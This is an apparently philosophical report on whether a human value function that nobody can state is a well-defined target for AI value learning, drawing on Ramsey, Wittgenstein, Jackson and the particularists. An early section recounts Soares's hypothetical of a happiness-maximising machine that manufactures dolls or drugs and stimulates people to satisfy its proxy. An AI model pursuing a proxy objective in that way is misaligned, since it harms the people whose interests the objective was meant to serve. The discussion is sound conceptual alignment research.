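# Whether a human value function that no one can state is a well-defined target for value learning

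## What value learning assumes about its target

Value learning is an approach to building AI systems in which the system infers what people value from evidence about them, such as their choices or ratings, and then acts on what it has inferred. Researchers proposed it because nobody can write down everything that people care about. What the system learns is usually a value function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good that outcome is for someone, or according to someone. (In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, "value function" means something else, namely expected future reward. The nearest equivalent there is the reward function, a number for each state, action or history.)

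A system that infers something can be wrong, so there must be something for it to be wrong about, which we can call the target. Value learning seems to assume that this target exists before the learning starts, as a definite function that belongs to a person even though the person could never state it.

### Functions and the rules that state them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012), a function in set theory is a set of ordered pairs, input first and output second, in which no input appears with two different outputs. This standard definition doesn't require a formula. Two functions are the same if they contain the same pairs. On a rival conception, a function is a rule for getting from the input to the output. The rules "x + 1" and "(x + 2) − 1" are different because they involve different steps, but they produce the same set of pairs.

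A function in extension is a set of input-output pairs, whether or not any rule expresses it. According to *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, Peter Lejeune Dirichlet proposed this idea in 1829, and mathematicians thought it far too general to be useful until 1870.

For example, Anna has three ways to spend a Saturday. Rule A gives two points for each friend with her, and rule B gives one point for each hour outdoors.

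| Outcome | Rule A: 2 × friends | Rule B: hours outdoors | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour hill walk with two friends | 2 × 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Two-hour picnic with one friend | 2 × 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Evening at home alone | 2 × 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rules define the same function if the domain (the set of inputs) contains only these three outcomes. Adding a fourth outcome, dinner indoors with three friends, means they define different functions, because rule A scores it 6 and rule B scores it 0. A learner that knew only the three scores in the table could not tell which rule to apply to the dinner.

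de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, applies the pairing idea to people directly. A person's values are a set of pairs, each consisting of an outcome and a number, for every outcome the person cares about. The number reflects how the person would judge the outcome on encountering it, so the set includes outcomes that have never crossed their mind. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, though he has never had occasion to show it. He writes V for the whole set and V′ for the AI's representation of it. The AI forms V′ from the person's behaviour and then maximises V′.

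### Why anyone would want to learn values

The main argument for value learning is that hand-written objectives go wrong. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a very capable system whose programmers have told it to cure cancer. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on.

Soares's fuller example is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a recogniser of happy faces, voices and body language, then build a machine that maximises the happiness the recogniser detects. Soares points out that such a machine would mostly manufacture cheap animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. Three quantities matter here: how many human-shaped things look happy, how large they are, and how much moral worth they have. In ordinary life almost everything that looks like a happy human is a human, about two metres tall,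 so nobody thinks to mention size or moral worth. Hibbard's goal covers only the number, so a machine that maximises it would make things that are very small and have very little moral worth.

Adding restrictions does not fix this, because the machine still maximises the count. If the programmers require real humans, it can drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate their brains' pleasure centres directly.

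Soares's remedy is a level of indirection. Writing a formal criterion for recognising a cat in a video is "difficult if not impossible", yet engineers train systems that recognise cats, and perhaps they could train a system to rate outcomes in a similar way. Daniel Dewey had suggested something related in 2011. According to LessWrong's entry on *value learning*, Dewey's agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions (the economist's name for functions of this kind) and gives each a probability based on its interactions so far. This method already makes an assumption about the target. If a function has a 30% probability, there must be something it has a 30% probability of being, presumably the right one.

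Ambitious value learning aims to learn the whole human value function. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the researcher Rohin Shah describes a system that learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. The closest existing technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. An ambitious value learner should be better than people at pursuing what they care about, whereas a system that imitates them can at best match them. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and any data he likes, including data from experiments that put a person in a simulated world with false memories of their life so far. He asks whether the approach works even then, and he expects to argue that it is difficult and probably the wrong goal.

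The narrower alternative is a system that learns someone's immediate aims, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano notes that the ambitious learner must also handle questions on which people are unsure or inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. He thinks there is probably no unified notion of "what I want" in many of these cases.

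### Three strengths of "unspecifiable"

People who say that human values cannot be specified may mean any of three things:

1. Nobody can now state the rule.
2. No finite rule in non-evaluative words exists. "Kind acts are better than cruel ones" may be true, but no description of bodies, movements and brain states picks out exactly the kind acts.
3. No rule of any kind exists. The pairing is there, but no finite statement generates it, whatever vocabulary one allows.

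The case for value learning needs only the claim that no one can write the value function by hand, and the usual examples support only that claim. Nobody could have written a cat recogniser by hand, but a trained one is a finite program, so a rule that does the job tolerably well existed all along. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that a mathematically complete utility function is impossible to specify, because no physical computer could map and evaluate all the possibilities. This is a good argument against listing a value for every possibility but a poor one against specifying a rule, since a rule as short as "x + 1" settles the output for infinitely many numbers.

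De Font-Reaulx thinks that researchers have overrated the complexity of values in any case. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens health and bodily integrity, which nearly everyone values. Much of V, on his account, follows from other parts of V together with the person's beliefs about causes:

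V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the value that outcome o has in itself, and each Impact term is the amount by which o changes expected value by changing the chance of a further outcome x. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected value is −4 with the vaccination and −10 without it, so the Impact is 6. If she attaches no value to the injection itself, the value of being vaccinated is also 6.

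The formula is a compact rule that would greatly reduce the data a learner needs. But it takes r as an input, so it still leaves open whether anyone could state r, or whether a person has a definite r at all.

### Three demands in "well-defined"

Whether a rule exists is a separate question from whether the target is well-defined. In this report, a target is well-defined if it meets three conditions, each of which can fail on its own: something picks out a function, it picks out only one, and that function assigns a value to every outcome in its domain.

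- *Something picks out a function.* "Each pebble's favourite colour" fails, because nothing about a pebble settles the matter.
- *It picks out only one.* "The function that pairs every parent with one of their children" fails as soon as some parent has two.
- *The function covers its domain.* "Each employee's wedding date" fails for employees who never married.

The second demand has to be relaxed slightly. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a value system as a ranking and notes that various functions can represent the same ranking. One function in that paper combines two values by the formula 2x + y. Doubling it to 4x + 2y changes every nonzero score but keeps the options in the same order, so the doubled function should not count as a second target. The demand fails when two functions are equally good candidates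 for the person's value function but rank some outcomes differently.

### Four questions

Arguments about whether people "have" a value function tend to mix four questions.

1. Does the function exist?
2. What makes it mine?
3. Does it cover every case?
4. Can anyone find it out?

For functions in extension, the first question is easy in small cases. If each of Anna's three Saturdays gets a whole number from 0 to 4, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible functions, and all of them exist in whatever sense mathematical objects do, including some that rank the evening alone above the hill walk. We therefore learn nothing about Anna from the fact that they exist. If one of the 125 is hers, some fact about her must make it so, and that fact might settle two of the scores and leave the third open. Even if all three scores are settled, we might be unable to find out what they are, just as no one will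 ever know how many words Julius Caesar spoke on his tenth birthday, although there was a definite number.

An exchange in the comments on Shah's essay shows how the first two questions get mixed together. People often deny that humans have a true utility function because human choices contradict one another. Shah replied that one could in principle rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. He is right that such a function exists if the ranking does, but this is trivial, since a function that gives 1 to the best sequence and 0 to all the others would qualify. The difficulty lies in what "best" means, which is part of the second question. A commenter objected that Shah's new phrasing was as obscure as the old one, because both contained normative terms with no clear way to reduce them to anything else. Shah agreed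 that he was speaking normatively.

De Font-Reaulx answers the second question by defining an outcome's value for a person by their own judgement when they encounter it. His closing example challenges this answer. Someone values smoking because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. He leaves open whether an AI should serve what this person wants or what they would want with accurate beliefs. These are two different value functions, and further observation of the smoker will not settle which one the system should learn.

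The third and fourth questions are just as easy to confuse. De Font-Reaulx's main concern is what he calls the value generalization problem, in which people reveal only a small part of V and the AI must predict the rest. On this view, unfamiliar outcomes are hard because the AI lacks evidence about how people value them. In a companion essay, *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah writes that people have not even developed the criteria by which they would judge situations no human has yet seen. If so, more data would not be enough, because there is not yet a value for the data to reveal. De Font-Reaulx seems plainly right about scorpions, since the value of the new case follows from old concerns. It is much less obvious that old concerns settle what kinds of creatures we should care about, one of the unfamiliar issues on Christiano's list.

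### How rarely researchers examine the assumption

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied what researchers take values to be. They started from four highly cited papers on training language models and other systems with human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, dropped papers that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of five annotators, all co-authors, read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it. The table gives four of the results, with the annotators' rate of agreement on each question. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

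| What the paper does | Share of papers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes "values" | 79% | 75.1% | 0.221 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.541 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.467 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.365 |

In this survey, "measurable" means that one can quantify values and record them as data with negligible loss of precision. So most of these papers treat values as precisely measurable without defining them.

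The 79% is the least reliable of the four figures, because annotators disagreed about a quarter of the time over whether a paper defined values at all. Kappa runs low when most answers fall on one side, but even a version that adjusts for this is 0.501. "Most papers" is therefore a safer reading than "four in five". The sample is also skewed, because the four starting papers all concern learning from human preferences, and papers that cite them will tend to use preferences and to maximise a learned score. Smart and colleagues say that the figure for utility maximisation is no surprise. The skew does not explain the missing definitions, since researchers can train a model on preferences and still define values.

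Another review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), similarly found many utility-based approaches but little reasoning about the learned functions beyond choosing the action with the highest score.

Smart and colleagues conclude that anyone who adopts preference optimisation is committed to a theory on which values are, among other things, individual, static and measurable on a single scale. That seems too strong, because an engineer can fit a reward function to make a chatbot more useful without holding any view about whether it matches anybody's values. Some researchers also deliberately leave open what human values are. Burns and colleagues (2023), whose paper is in the sample, write that researchers need not solve human values before they align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid catastrophe. Ambitious value learning cannot set the question aside,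 because its learned function is supposed to be right about what people care about, including in situations that no one has faced.

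## Do functions exist that no rule expresses?

By definition, a function in extension needs no rule, but the definition doesn't guarantee that functions without rules exist. In the 1920s, logicians argued about whether they do, though they were discussing classes and numbers, not values.

### Ramsey's break with Principia Mathematica

In *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13), Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Their account of classes relied on propositional functions. Russell explained in *My Philosophical Development* (1959) that they took a propositional function to be an expression containing a variable, such as "x is human", which becomes an ordinary sentence when a name replaces the variable. A class in their system consists of the things for which some propositional function is true, so every class has a defining property that the notation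 can express.

The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey thought it too narrow to admit only classes that have a defining property. In *The Foundations of Mathematics*, Ramsey (1925) granted that every finite class has one. For example, "x = a or x = b" defines the class of a and b. But nobody can write out an infinite series of identities, so an infinite class might have no defining property. Ramsey called it a common mistake to disregard such classes because we can't single them out, since any statement about "all classes" covers them too.

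Ramsey's example is a heaven with infinitely many male angels and equally many female ones. They could all be paired off even if no relation, such as marriage, actually paired them. Georg Cantor's definition of "same number" requires only that such a pairing be possible, whereas *Principia* requires an expressible relation that does the pairing. Ramsey thought it was an empirical question whether inexpressible classes exist, and he did not claim to know that they do. He objected that Whitehead and Russell had ruled them out by definition.

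He replaced their notion with the propositional function in extension, which is any correlation, "practicable or impracticable", that pairs each individual with exactly one proposition. The right-hand column below is his example.

| Individual | "x is wise" | A function in extension |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates | Socrates is wise | Queen Anne is dead |
| Plato | Plato is wise | Einstein is a great man |

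The propositions in the middle column attribute the same property to two men. Those in the right column are unrelated to each other and to Socrates and Plato.

Ramsey needed something this permissive partly because of identity. *Principia* treats x and y as identical if they share all their properties of a certain basic kind. Ludwig Wittgenstein had objected that two distinct things might share all their properties, and Ramsey agreed. But rejecting that definition meant losing "x = a or x = b", and with it any guarantee that there are classes with exactly two members. Trueman (2011) points out in *Propositional Functions in Extension* that it would then not even be a truth of logic that 1 and 2 are different numbers. Ramsey defines 1 as the class of all one-member classes and 2 as the class of all two-member classes, so if there were no classes of either size, 1 and 2 would both be the empty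 class.

Ramsey redefined x = y to mean that every function in extension gives x and y equivalent propositions. If x and y are the same thing, this holds trivially. If they are different, some function assigns p to x and not-p to y, so the condition fails. The function can be arbitrary, so nobody has to find a property that tells x and y apart.

He also needed it for the axiom of choice, which *Principia* calls the multiplicative axiom. According to this axiom, for any collection of non-empty classes that do not overlap, there is a class containing exactly one member of each. Russell illustrated it with a millionaire who had infinitely many pairs of socks. With boots, "take the left one" selects one from each pair, but no such rule works for socks. Russell reports Ramsey's answer that no rule is needed, because infinitely many arbitrary choices are as legitimate in logic as finitely many.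 We can't make them all because we are mortal, but logicians should ignore that. Ramsey himself called the axiom "the most evident tautology", provided that "class" means any set of things, definable or not.

### What Wittgenstein's objections leave standing

Wittgenstein attacked the new definition of identity in a June 1927 letter to Ramsey, which Nakano (2020) quotes and interprets in *On Ramsey's reason to amend Principia Mathematica's logicism and Wittgenstein's reaction*. Wittgenstein considers two cases in the letter.

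Suppose first that "a" and "b" name different things. Some function then assigns the proposition p to a and the proposition not-p to b. The statement "a = b" is false, but we should still be able to suppose that it is true. If we do, and write "a" in place of "b", the function has to assign both p and not-p to a. The function then becomes nonsense, and so does the definition that relies on it.

Now suppose that "c" and "d" name the same thing. Ramsey's condition is then a tautology, and it remains one even if we wrongly suppose that c and d differ, because no function separates them. In both cases, the condition fails to express what we supposed.

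Nakano reads the argument as depending on Wittgenstein's view that an equation tries to assert something, whereas a tautology asserts nothing. If the argument succeeds, Ramsey loses his definition of identity. Nakano quotes the philosopher Michael Potter's remark that class, identity and function in extension are a "job lot", which Ramsey must keep or give up together. That holds within Ramsey's attempt to derive all of mathematics from logic, but a mathematician who takes sets and identity as starting points can keep arbitrary pairings without Ramsey's definition.

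Sandu (2015), in *Frege, Russell, Ramsey and the Notion of an Arbitrary Function*, reports another of Wittgenstein's objections, this one to the table itself. The word "Socrates" in the left-hand column only marks a row, so numerals or coloured squares would do just as well. The word names a man in "Socrates is wise" but not when it labels a row, so the table does not give us a proposition about Socrates.

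Peter Sullivan developed the criticism by asking how much one needs to know to identify a function. If a function turns "John" into "John is tall", we can delete the name, recover "x is tall", and work out that "Peter" gives "Peter is tall". If a function in extension pairs John with "Paris is beautiful", we learn nothing about what it pairs with Peter. We would need to know all of its values to identify it.

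Trueman found a counterexample to Sullivan's contrast. He used ordinary logical means to construct a function that yields a tautology for every name except "Plato", so a single value does not identify this function either. The contrast holds only for the simplest functions, such as "x is tall". Sandu warns against making too much of the example, which depends on a special convention about quantifiers. Trueman still agrees with Wittgenstein and Sullivan that Ramsey's notion is incoherent. He finds Wittgenstein's remarks too unclear to settle the matter and offers a clearer criticism in the same spirit. According to Sandu, this criticism draws on the point about row labels.

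None of this is a serious problem for value functions. The objection about labels is a reason not to call Ramsey's table a *propositional* function, since a propositional function's outputs are supposed to be statements about its inputs. A value function's outputs are numbers, such as the 4 we pair with Anna's hill walk, and they aren't meant to be statements about its inputs.

Sullivan's observation matters more, although he was writing about logic. If Anna's values were an arbitrary pairing of options with scores, a learner could infer nothing from her scores for three Saturdays about how she would score dinner with three friends. Value learning therefore requires that the function not only exist but also have enough pattern for some of its values to be evidence about the others.

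### The demand for a method

Other critics thought that a function had to have a law. Gottlob Frege, whose logic Whitehead and Russell built on, held that "y is a function of x" has no sense until one supplies the law connecting x and y. Sandu also cites Frege's argument that a finite mind can grasp an infinite class only through a concept, not by listing its members.

Constructivists use a stricter definition, on which a function is a method for getting from each input to its output. They hold that nobody is entitled to say a function exists unless they could, at least in principle, provide the method. On this view, there is no function that makes the infinite selection of socks, not even one we can't describe. L. E. J. Brouwer and, for a time, Hermann Weyl held views of this kind, and Ramsey wrote that he wanted to save mathematics from their "Bolshevik menace".

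The classical reply relies on the axiom of choice. Mathematicians use it to prove that functions exist without saying how to compute them, and much of modern mathematics depends on such proofs. Ramsey accused the constructivists of giving up many of the most fruitful methods of analysis for no better reason than private prejudice. He is right about what they give up, but this doesn't refute constructivism, because someone who denies that there is a function choosing one sock from each of infinitely many pairs will also reject the axiom that guarantees it.

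Ramsey's view also has problems. Rudolf Carnap called it "theological mathematics" because it relies on functions already existing for our definitions to pick out (Armendt 2003, *Frank Plumpton Ramsey*). Ramsey later moved away from it, and his friend Richard Braithwaite reported that in 1929 he converted to a finitist view, which denies that any infinite collection actually exists. Looking back thirty years later, Russell wrote only, "I hope his theories are valid."

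### Counting definitions

If we side with Ramsey, we can ask how many functions have no definition. A definition is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so we can put all definitions in a single list, ordered by length and then alphabetically.

We can't do the same for functions, even if we consider only those that give each whole number either 0 or 1. Suppose someone claims to have a complete list f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define a new function g by

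g(n) = 1 − fₙ(n)

This g differs from f₁ at the number 1, from f₂ at the number 2, and so on, so it is not on the list. The same construction produces a missing function for any other list. There are more functions than definitions, so some functions have no definition. Sandu and Jaakko Hintikka used this kind of counting to argue that anyone who recognises only definable classes must leave out most subsets of an infinite domain.

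The argument has a well-known problem, which is a version of Richard's paradox. Suppose that f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on are all the functions of this kind that anyone can define in English. The previous paragraph defined g in English, so g should be on the list, yet it can't be. Ramsey's solution was to say that "define" is ambiguous. A definition that mentions all the definitions of one level belongs to a higher level, and no level includes every way a symbol can have a meaning.

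Each precise language leaves some functions undefined, but a richer language may define some of these, so it does not follow that some function is undefinable in every language. Logicians have constructed models of set theory in which every set has a definition, although the statement that there are uncountably many sets is true in each model. The strongest claim about human values, that no rule of any kind expresses them, is therefore harder to establish than it looks.

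### Three hundred yes-or-no features

The infinite case may also be the wrong one for values, since people can distinguish only so many outcomes. Suppose that 300 yes-or-no features describe every outcome: whether Anna is outdoors, whether anyone is in pain, and so on. If the features can vary independently, there are 2³⁰⁰ outcomes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Suppose also that the value function is as simple as possible and marks each outcome as either good or not good. (This assumes that two outcomes with the same features never differ in value, an assumption of the kind philosophers call supervenience.)

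Nobody could write this table down, because the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms and each would have to store about 20 billion entries. But the table is still a finite object with a definite entry in every row. Most constructivists would accept it in principle, because looking up a row is a method. The table also has a trivial rule, which joins all the good outcomes with "or", as Ramsey did for the class of a and b. Some rule therefore always exists when there are finitely many outcomes, and the interesting question is whether there is a short one.

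For most tables there isn't, as we can see by counting in a smaller case. Three features give 8 outcomes, and since each is either good or not good, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. Let a description be a string of 0s and 1s in some fixed code, so that each string describes at most one table. The number of strings with fewer than five digits, including the empty string, is

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31

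So at most 31 of the 256 tables have a description of fewer than five digits. Simply writing out the entries takes eight.

There are 2ᴺ possible tables with N binary entries, but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ binary strings with fewer than N − 10 digits. So fewer than one table in 1,024 has a description that saves more than ten digits. When N is 2 × 10⁹⁰, a saving of ten digits is negligible, so almost every possible value function on these outcomes has no description appreciably shorter than its full table. A cleverer code would change which tables have short descriptions, but it could not greatly increase their number.

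### What a finite brain computes

If a person's brain computes their value function, the function is not one of these patternless tables. Suppose that Anna's value function consists of the verdicts she would give if someone described each outcome to her. Her brain is finite, and a generous estimate is that describing it would take 10²⁰ digits, with 100,000 digits for how each of 10¹⁵ connections between nerve cells works. We can then state a rule for the whole table, which is to use the laws of physics to work out what verdict a brain of this description would give on each outcome. The rule is enormous, but it is shorter than the table by a factor of about 10⁷⁰.

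Her value function could then be stated, even though no one has stated it. Elsewhere in *My Philosophical Development*, Russell remarks that someone who uses a word correctly need not be able to say what it means, any more than a planet has to know Kepler's laws. Anna's verdicts could likewise follow a rule she doesn't know. The rule describes cells and physics, so it doesn't use evaluative words. It would be of little use, though, because a person could read all 10²⁰ digits without learning what Anna cares about.

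The argument needs some qualifications:

- Anna may give different verdicts when she is tired, or when she hears about the outcomes in a different order. The rule then has to specify her condition, and different conditions may produce different tables.
- If physical quantities vary continuously, an exact description of a brain might need infinitely many digits. This probably matters little for stable verdicts, since a verdict that depended on the thousandth decimal place would not survive the random motion of molecules in the brain.
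- The argument applies only to what Anna's brain would do. If what is good for her depends on facts that she would never detect, a description of her brain need not settle it.

As with the 125 ways of scoring Anna's Saturdays, every possible table exists, but that doesn't make any of them hers. Her actual verdicts would not narrow the choice much. If Anna judged a new outcome every second for eighty years, she would get through about 2.5 billion rows, leaving about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Each way of filling in the remaining rows gives a different table that agrees with everything she ever said. Some further fact about her would have to determine which table is hers, and Saul Kripke argued that even for a rule as simple as addition, it is hard to say what such a fact could be.

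## From descriptive facts to a value function

The table of 300 features relied on supervenience, which in its general form means that value cannot differ unless the descriptive facts differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. A second embezzlement that matched the first in every descriptive respect, including the sum, the method, the customers' trust and all the consequences, could not be right.

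Supervenience ensures that outcomes with the same complete description have the same value. So if outcomes have values at all, value is a function of the descriptive facts. The philosopher Frank Jackson drew the stronger conclusion in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) that every ethical claim has a purely descriptive equivalent.

### Jackson's disjunction

Brandom (2006) quotes the argument in the seminar notes *Jackson—Week 6*. The argument uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. It applies to any sentence E that contains ethical words, such as "Someone has acted wrongly".

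1. List the worlds in which E is true: w₁, w₂ and so on.
2. For each of these worlds, write a sentence that gives its full descriptive nature: D₁, D₂ and so on.
3. Join these sentences with "or" to make one long sentence D.
4. E entails D, because any world in which E is true is on the list and fits its own description.
5. D entails E. Suppose that some world fitted D₁ but E was false there. That world would match w₁ in every descriptive respect and differ from it ethically, which supervenience rules out.

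D contains no ethical words, yet it is true in exactly the worlds where E is true.

The table sets out a small case in full. All but the last row comes from *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), in which Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe how our verdict on an act may change as we learn more about it. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we hear that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we judge it right. When we hear that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again.

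| Breaking the promise saves a life | It costs many more lives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Wrong |
| Yes | No | Right |
| Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Wrong |

If nothing else matters, joining the three "wrong" rows with "or" gives a descriptive condition that is true exactly when breaking the promise is wrong. This condition can be shortened: breaking the promise is wrong unless it saves a life without leading to the loss of many more. Jackson's argument doesn't guarantee that the full list for real acts can also be shortened.

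The same construction works for a value function. For each possible score, we collect the worlds with that score and join their descriptions into one descriptive condition for that score.

Brandom questions whether all possible worlds fit into a single list, as numbering them w₁, w₂, w₃ assumes. There are presumably infinitely many, and they don't fit if Newtonian worlds are possible, because a particle in such a world can occupy any of a continuum of positions. D would then have uncountably many parts, and Brandom asks what a language with such sentences would look like. This is a serious problem for D as a sentence, but the class of worlds where E is true doesn't depend on anyone being able to write D, as Ramsey insisted about classes in general. D is the enormous look-up table again, with "or" between its rows, so the argument leaves open whether any finite rule in non-evaluative words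 exists.

### How much supervenience the argument needs

Weak supervenience is not enough for step 5, because it compares things only within a single world and step 5 compares different worlds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, weak supervenience allows the right acts to be those that maximise happiness in some worlds and those that obey Kant's moral law in others. E could then be false in a world that fits D₁. Strong supervenience rules this out by comparing things across all possible worlds. Global supervenience, which compares worlds as wholes, also rules it out for a sentence such as E.

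Jackson extends his conclusion from sentences to predicates, claiming that some descriptive predicate applies to all and only the right acts in every world. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects to this step. He grants that the conclusion follows from stronger supervenience claims, but finds them more dubious than the one Jackson cites. A symmetrical world shows why comparing whole worlds might not be enough. Suppose it contains two acts that are alike in every descriptive respect, and that one is right and the other wrong. If every descriptive duplicate of this world also contains one right act and one wrong act, the duplicates have the same overall ethical pattern, yet no descriptive predicate applies to the right act alone.

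The gap matters less for value learning, which usually scores whole outcomes. Global supervenience ensures that two complete histories with the same description get the same score. Even a version limited to worlds with the actual laws of nature might be enough. Gideon Rosen called supervenience the least controversial thesis in metaethics, but he denies that it holds across every metaphysically possible world. His objection matters to Jackson, whose conclusion covers all those worlds, but much less to someone building an AI system, which can only bring about outcomes that the actual laws allow.

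The choice of descriptive facts is more important in practice. Brandom points out that moral facts do not supervene on the facts as stated in just any descriptive vocabulary. In a vocabulary that only sorts things by whether they weigh at least one gram, a rescue and a murder may have the same description. A machine's sensors can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a camera's recording of a man walking away with an old woman's bag would be identical whether he was stealing it or carrying it for her. Then no function from recordings to values gives the right answer in both cases, although a function from the full facts may. If the function is meant to give value according to Anna, the full facts have to include facts about Anna.

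Supervenience also leaves open whether anything has value. Someone who thinks that nothing could be good or bad can accept supervenience, because on that view there are no ethical differences to explain. Jackson's argument therefore assumes that there are evaluative facts and does not show it.

Most critics focus on Jackson's final step, where he concludes that ethical properties *are* descriptive properties because the two always go together. In *Naturalism and Normativity* (with Lovibond), David McNaughton and Piers Rawling accept supervenience but hold that normative facts are a separate kind of fact. Suikkanen's *Non-Naturalism* describes a picture of this sort, in which God first creates a world with all its natural properties and must then add the moral properties and the laws that tie them to the natural ones. Value learning doesn't depend on who is right, because Jackson and his opponents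 can agree on which outcomes go with which values.

### Values without a code

John McDowell and the moral particularists deny that anyone can turn morality into rules, which seems to conflict with Jackson's result. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires. Being gentle with people's feelings isn't enough, because a kind person must also be able to tell when an act will upset one person but what matters is that another person has a right to it. Similarly, to understand why someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble, we need to see that the friend's trouble stood out to them. McDowell thinks no general ranking of concerns could settle in advance which fact should stand out.

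McDowell concludes that no reasonably adult moral outlook can be codified. However carefully a person writes down their principles, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong to that person. Their view may never have fitted a formula, so this need not mean they have changed their mind. McDowell uses Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule to argue that consistent judgement need not come from a hidden formula.

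Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy and Margaret Little go further and doubt that there are true moral principles linking natural features to moral ones. Philosophers often express this by calling evaluative classes shapeless, meaning that their members share no pattern that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. Little's example is cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party may all be cruel, but giving someone a painful spinal tap is not. She thinks we can't say what the cruel cases have in common without using the concept of cruelty.

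Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains how uncodifiability leads to shapelessness. If all right acts and no others shared a natural property, such as maximising happiness, we could write a principle linking that property to rightness. So if no such principle is possible, there is no such property. Dancy himself objects to defining particularism this way. He would expect the lack of pattern to remain even if moral properties turned out to be natural.

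### A shapeless class still has members

Jackson and the particularists can both be right about what exists. *Shapelessness in Context* (Väyrynen) traces shapelessness to a passage in which McDowell imagines a list of the items to which an evaluative term applies. However long the list, McDowell writes, there may be no way to group just those items together in terms from the level below the evaluative. McDowell already assumes that the term applies to some items and not to others. Jackson's D is the complete list, and shapelessness implies only that the list has no unifying pattern.

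The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a descriptive condition that is just an endless list of worlds a "gruesome entailment". Little argues that such a list is not a moral principle because it is too specific to explain anything, and Dancy expects a principle to be something people can use. These are good reasons to say that Jackson has not codified morality, but they don't show that there is no pairing of outcomes with values.

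Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, reaches a compatible conclusion about "thick" concepts such as tactfulness, which are more specific than goodness and seem to both evaluate and describe. She argues that anyone who thinks these two elements can't be separated must also accept shapelessness. Shapelessness doesn't threaten the claim that things have their evaluative properties because of their non-evaluative ones, as long as the claim is about the properties themselves. She finds the consequences for supervenience trickier, because they depend on which version of supervenience is meant.

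McDowell's view of disputed cases also allows a class to have definite members that no code picks out. He thinks a person can apply a concept correctly without a formula that proves the application correct. So when argument runs out and someone can only say "But don't you see?", there can still be a right answer, even if no hidden formula settles the matter.

### Learning a word from a few examples

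The existence of a shapeless class doesn't help a learner who has to recognise new members. Jackson, Pettit and Smith turn this into an argument against shapelessness. As Tsu reports it, people are finite and learn a word from a limited number of examples, yet they can apply it to new cases. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common, which the learner has come to recognise. The common feature could be complicated, and it could be a disjunction. If some games have feature F₁, others F₂ and the rest F₃, then they all have "F₁ or F₂ or F₃", even if, as Wittgenstein thought, games are linked only by overlapping similarities.

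They add that predicates apply to things because of what those things are like. For example, we ask people who defend abortion but oppose infanticide to point to a relevant difference between the two. If right acts had nothing in common at the natural level, it would be hard to believe that people could apply "right" so consistently.

Tsu gives several replies, which differ a good deal in strength:

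- **Nobody has stated the pattern.** Jay Garfield argued that people could learn a common feature only if it was short and clear, and no one has produced such a feature even for games. The cat recogniser is a counterexample to the general demand, because it learned a usable pattern that no programmer could have written down.
- **People may learn from typical examples.** Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognise penguins as birds than robins, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones. But "similar enough to a typical bird" is itself a pattern, even if no single feature belongs to every bird. Suppose that feathers count for 3, flying for 2 and laying eggs for 1, and that a bird needs at least 4. A robin scores 6, a penguin scores 4 and a bat scores 2.
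- **People may learn defaults with exceptions.** If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, and we withdraw this when we hear that Tweety is a penguin. A finite list of defaults and exceptions is still a rule, as the broken promise shows. If the exceptions never run out, we need another explanation of how people recognise the ones that nobody taught them.

Tsu uses jade as an example of a disjunctive class. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. He regards "jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial common feature that no particularist would deny, just as no one would deny that all acts of stealing and killing are either stealing or killing. This is a fair defence of particularism, but a learner can still learn such a class from samples of both minerals, because each has its own pattern. Learning becomes difficult when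 a class has so many unrelated parts that most new members belong to a part the learner has never seen.

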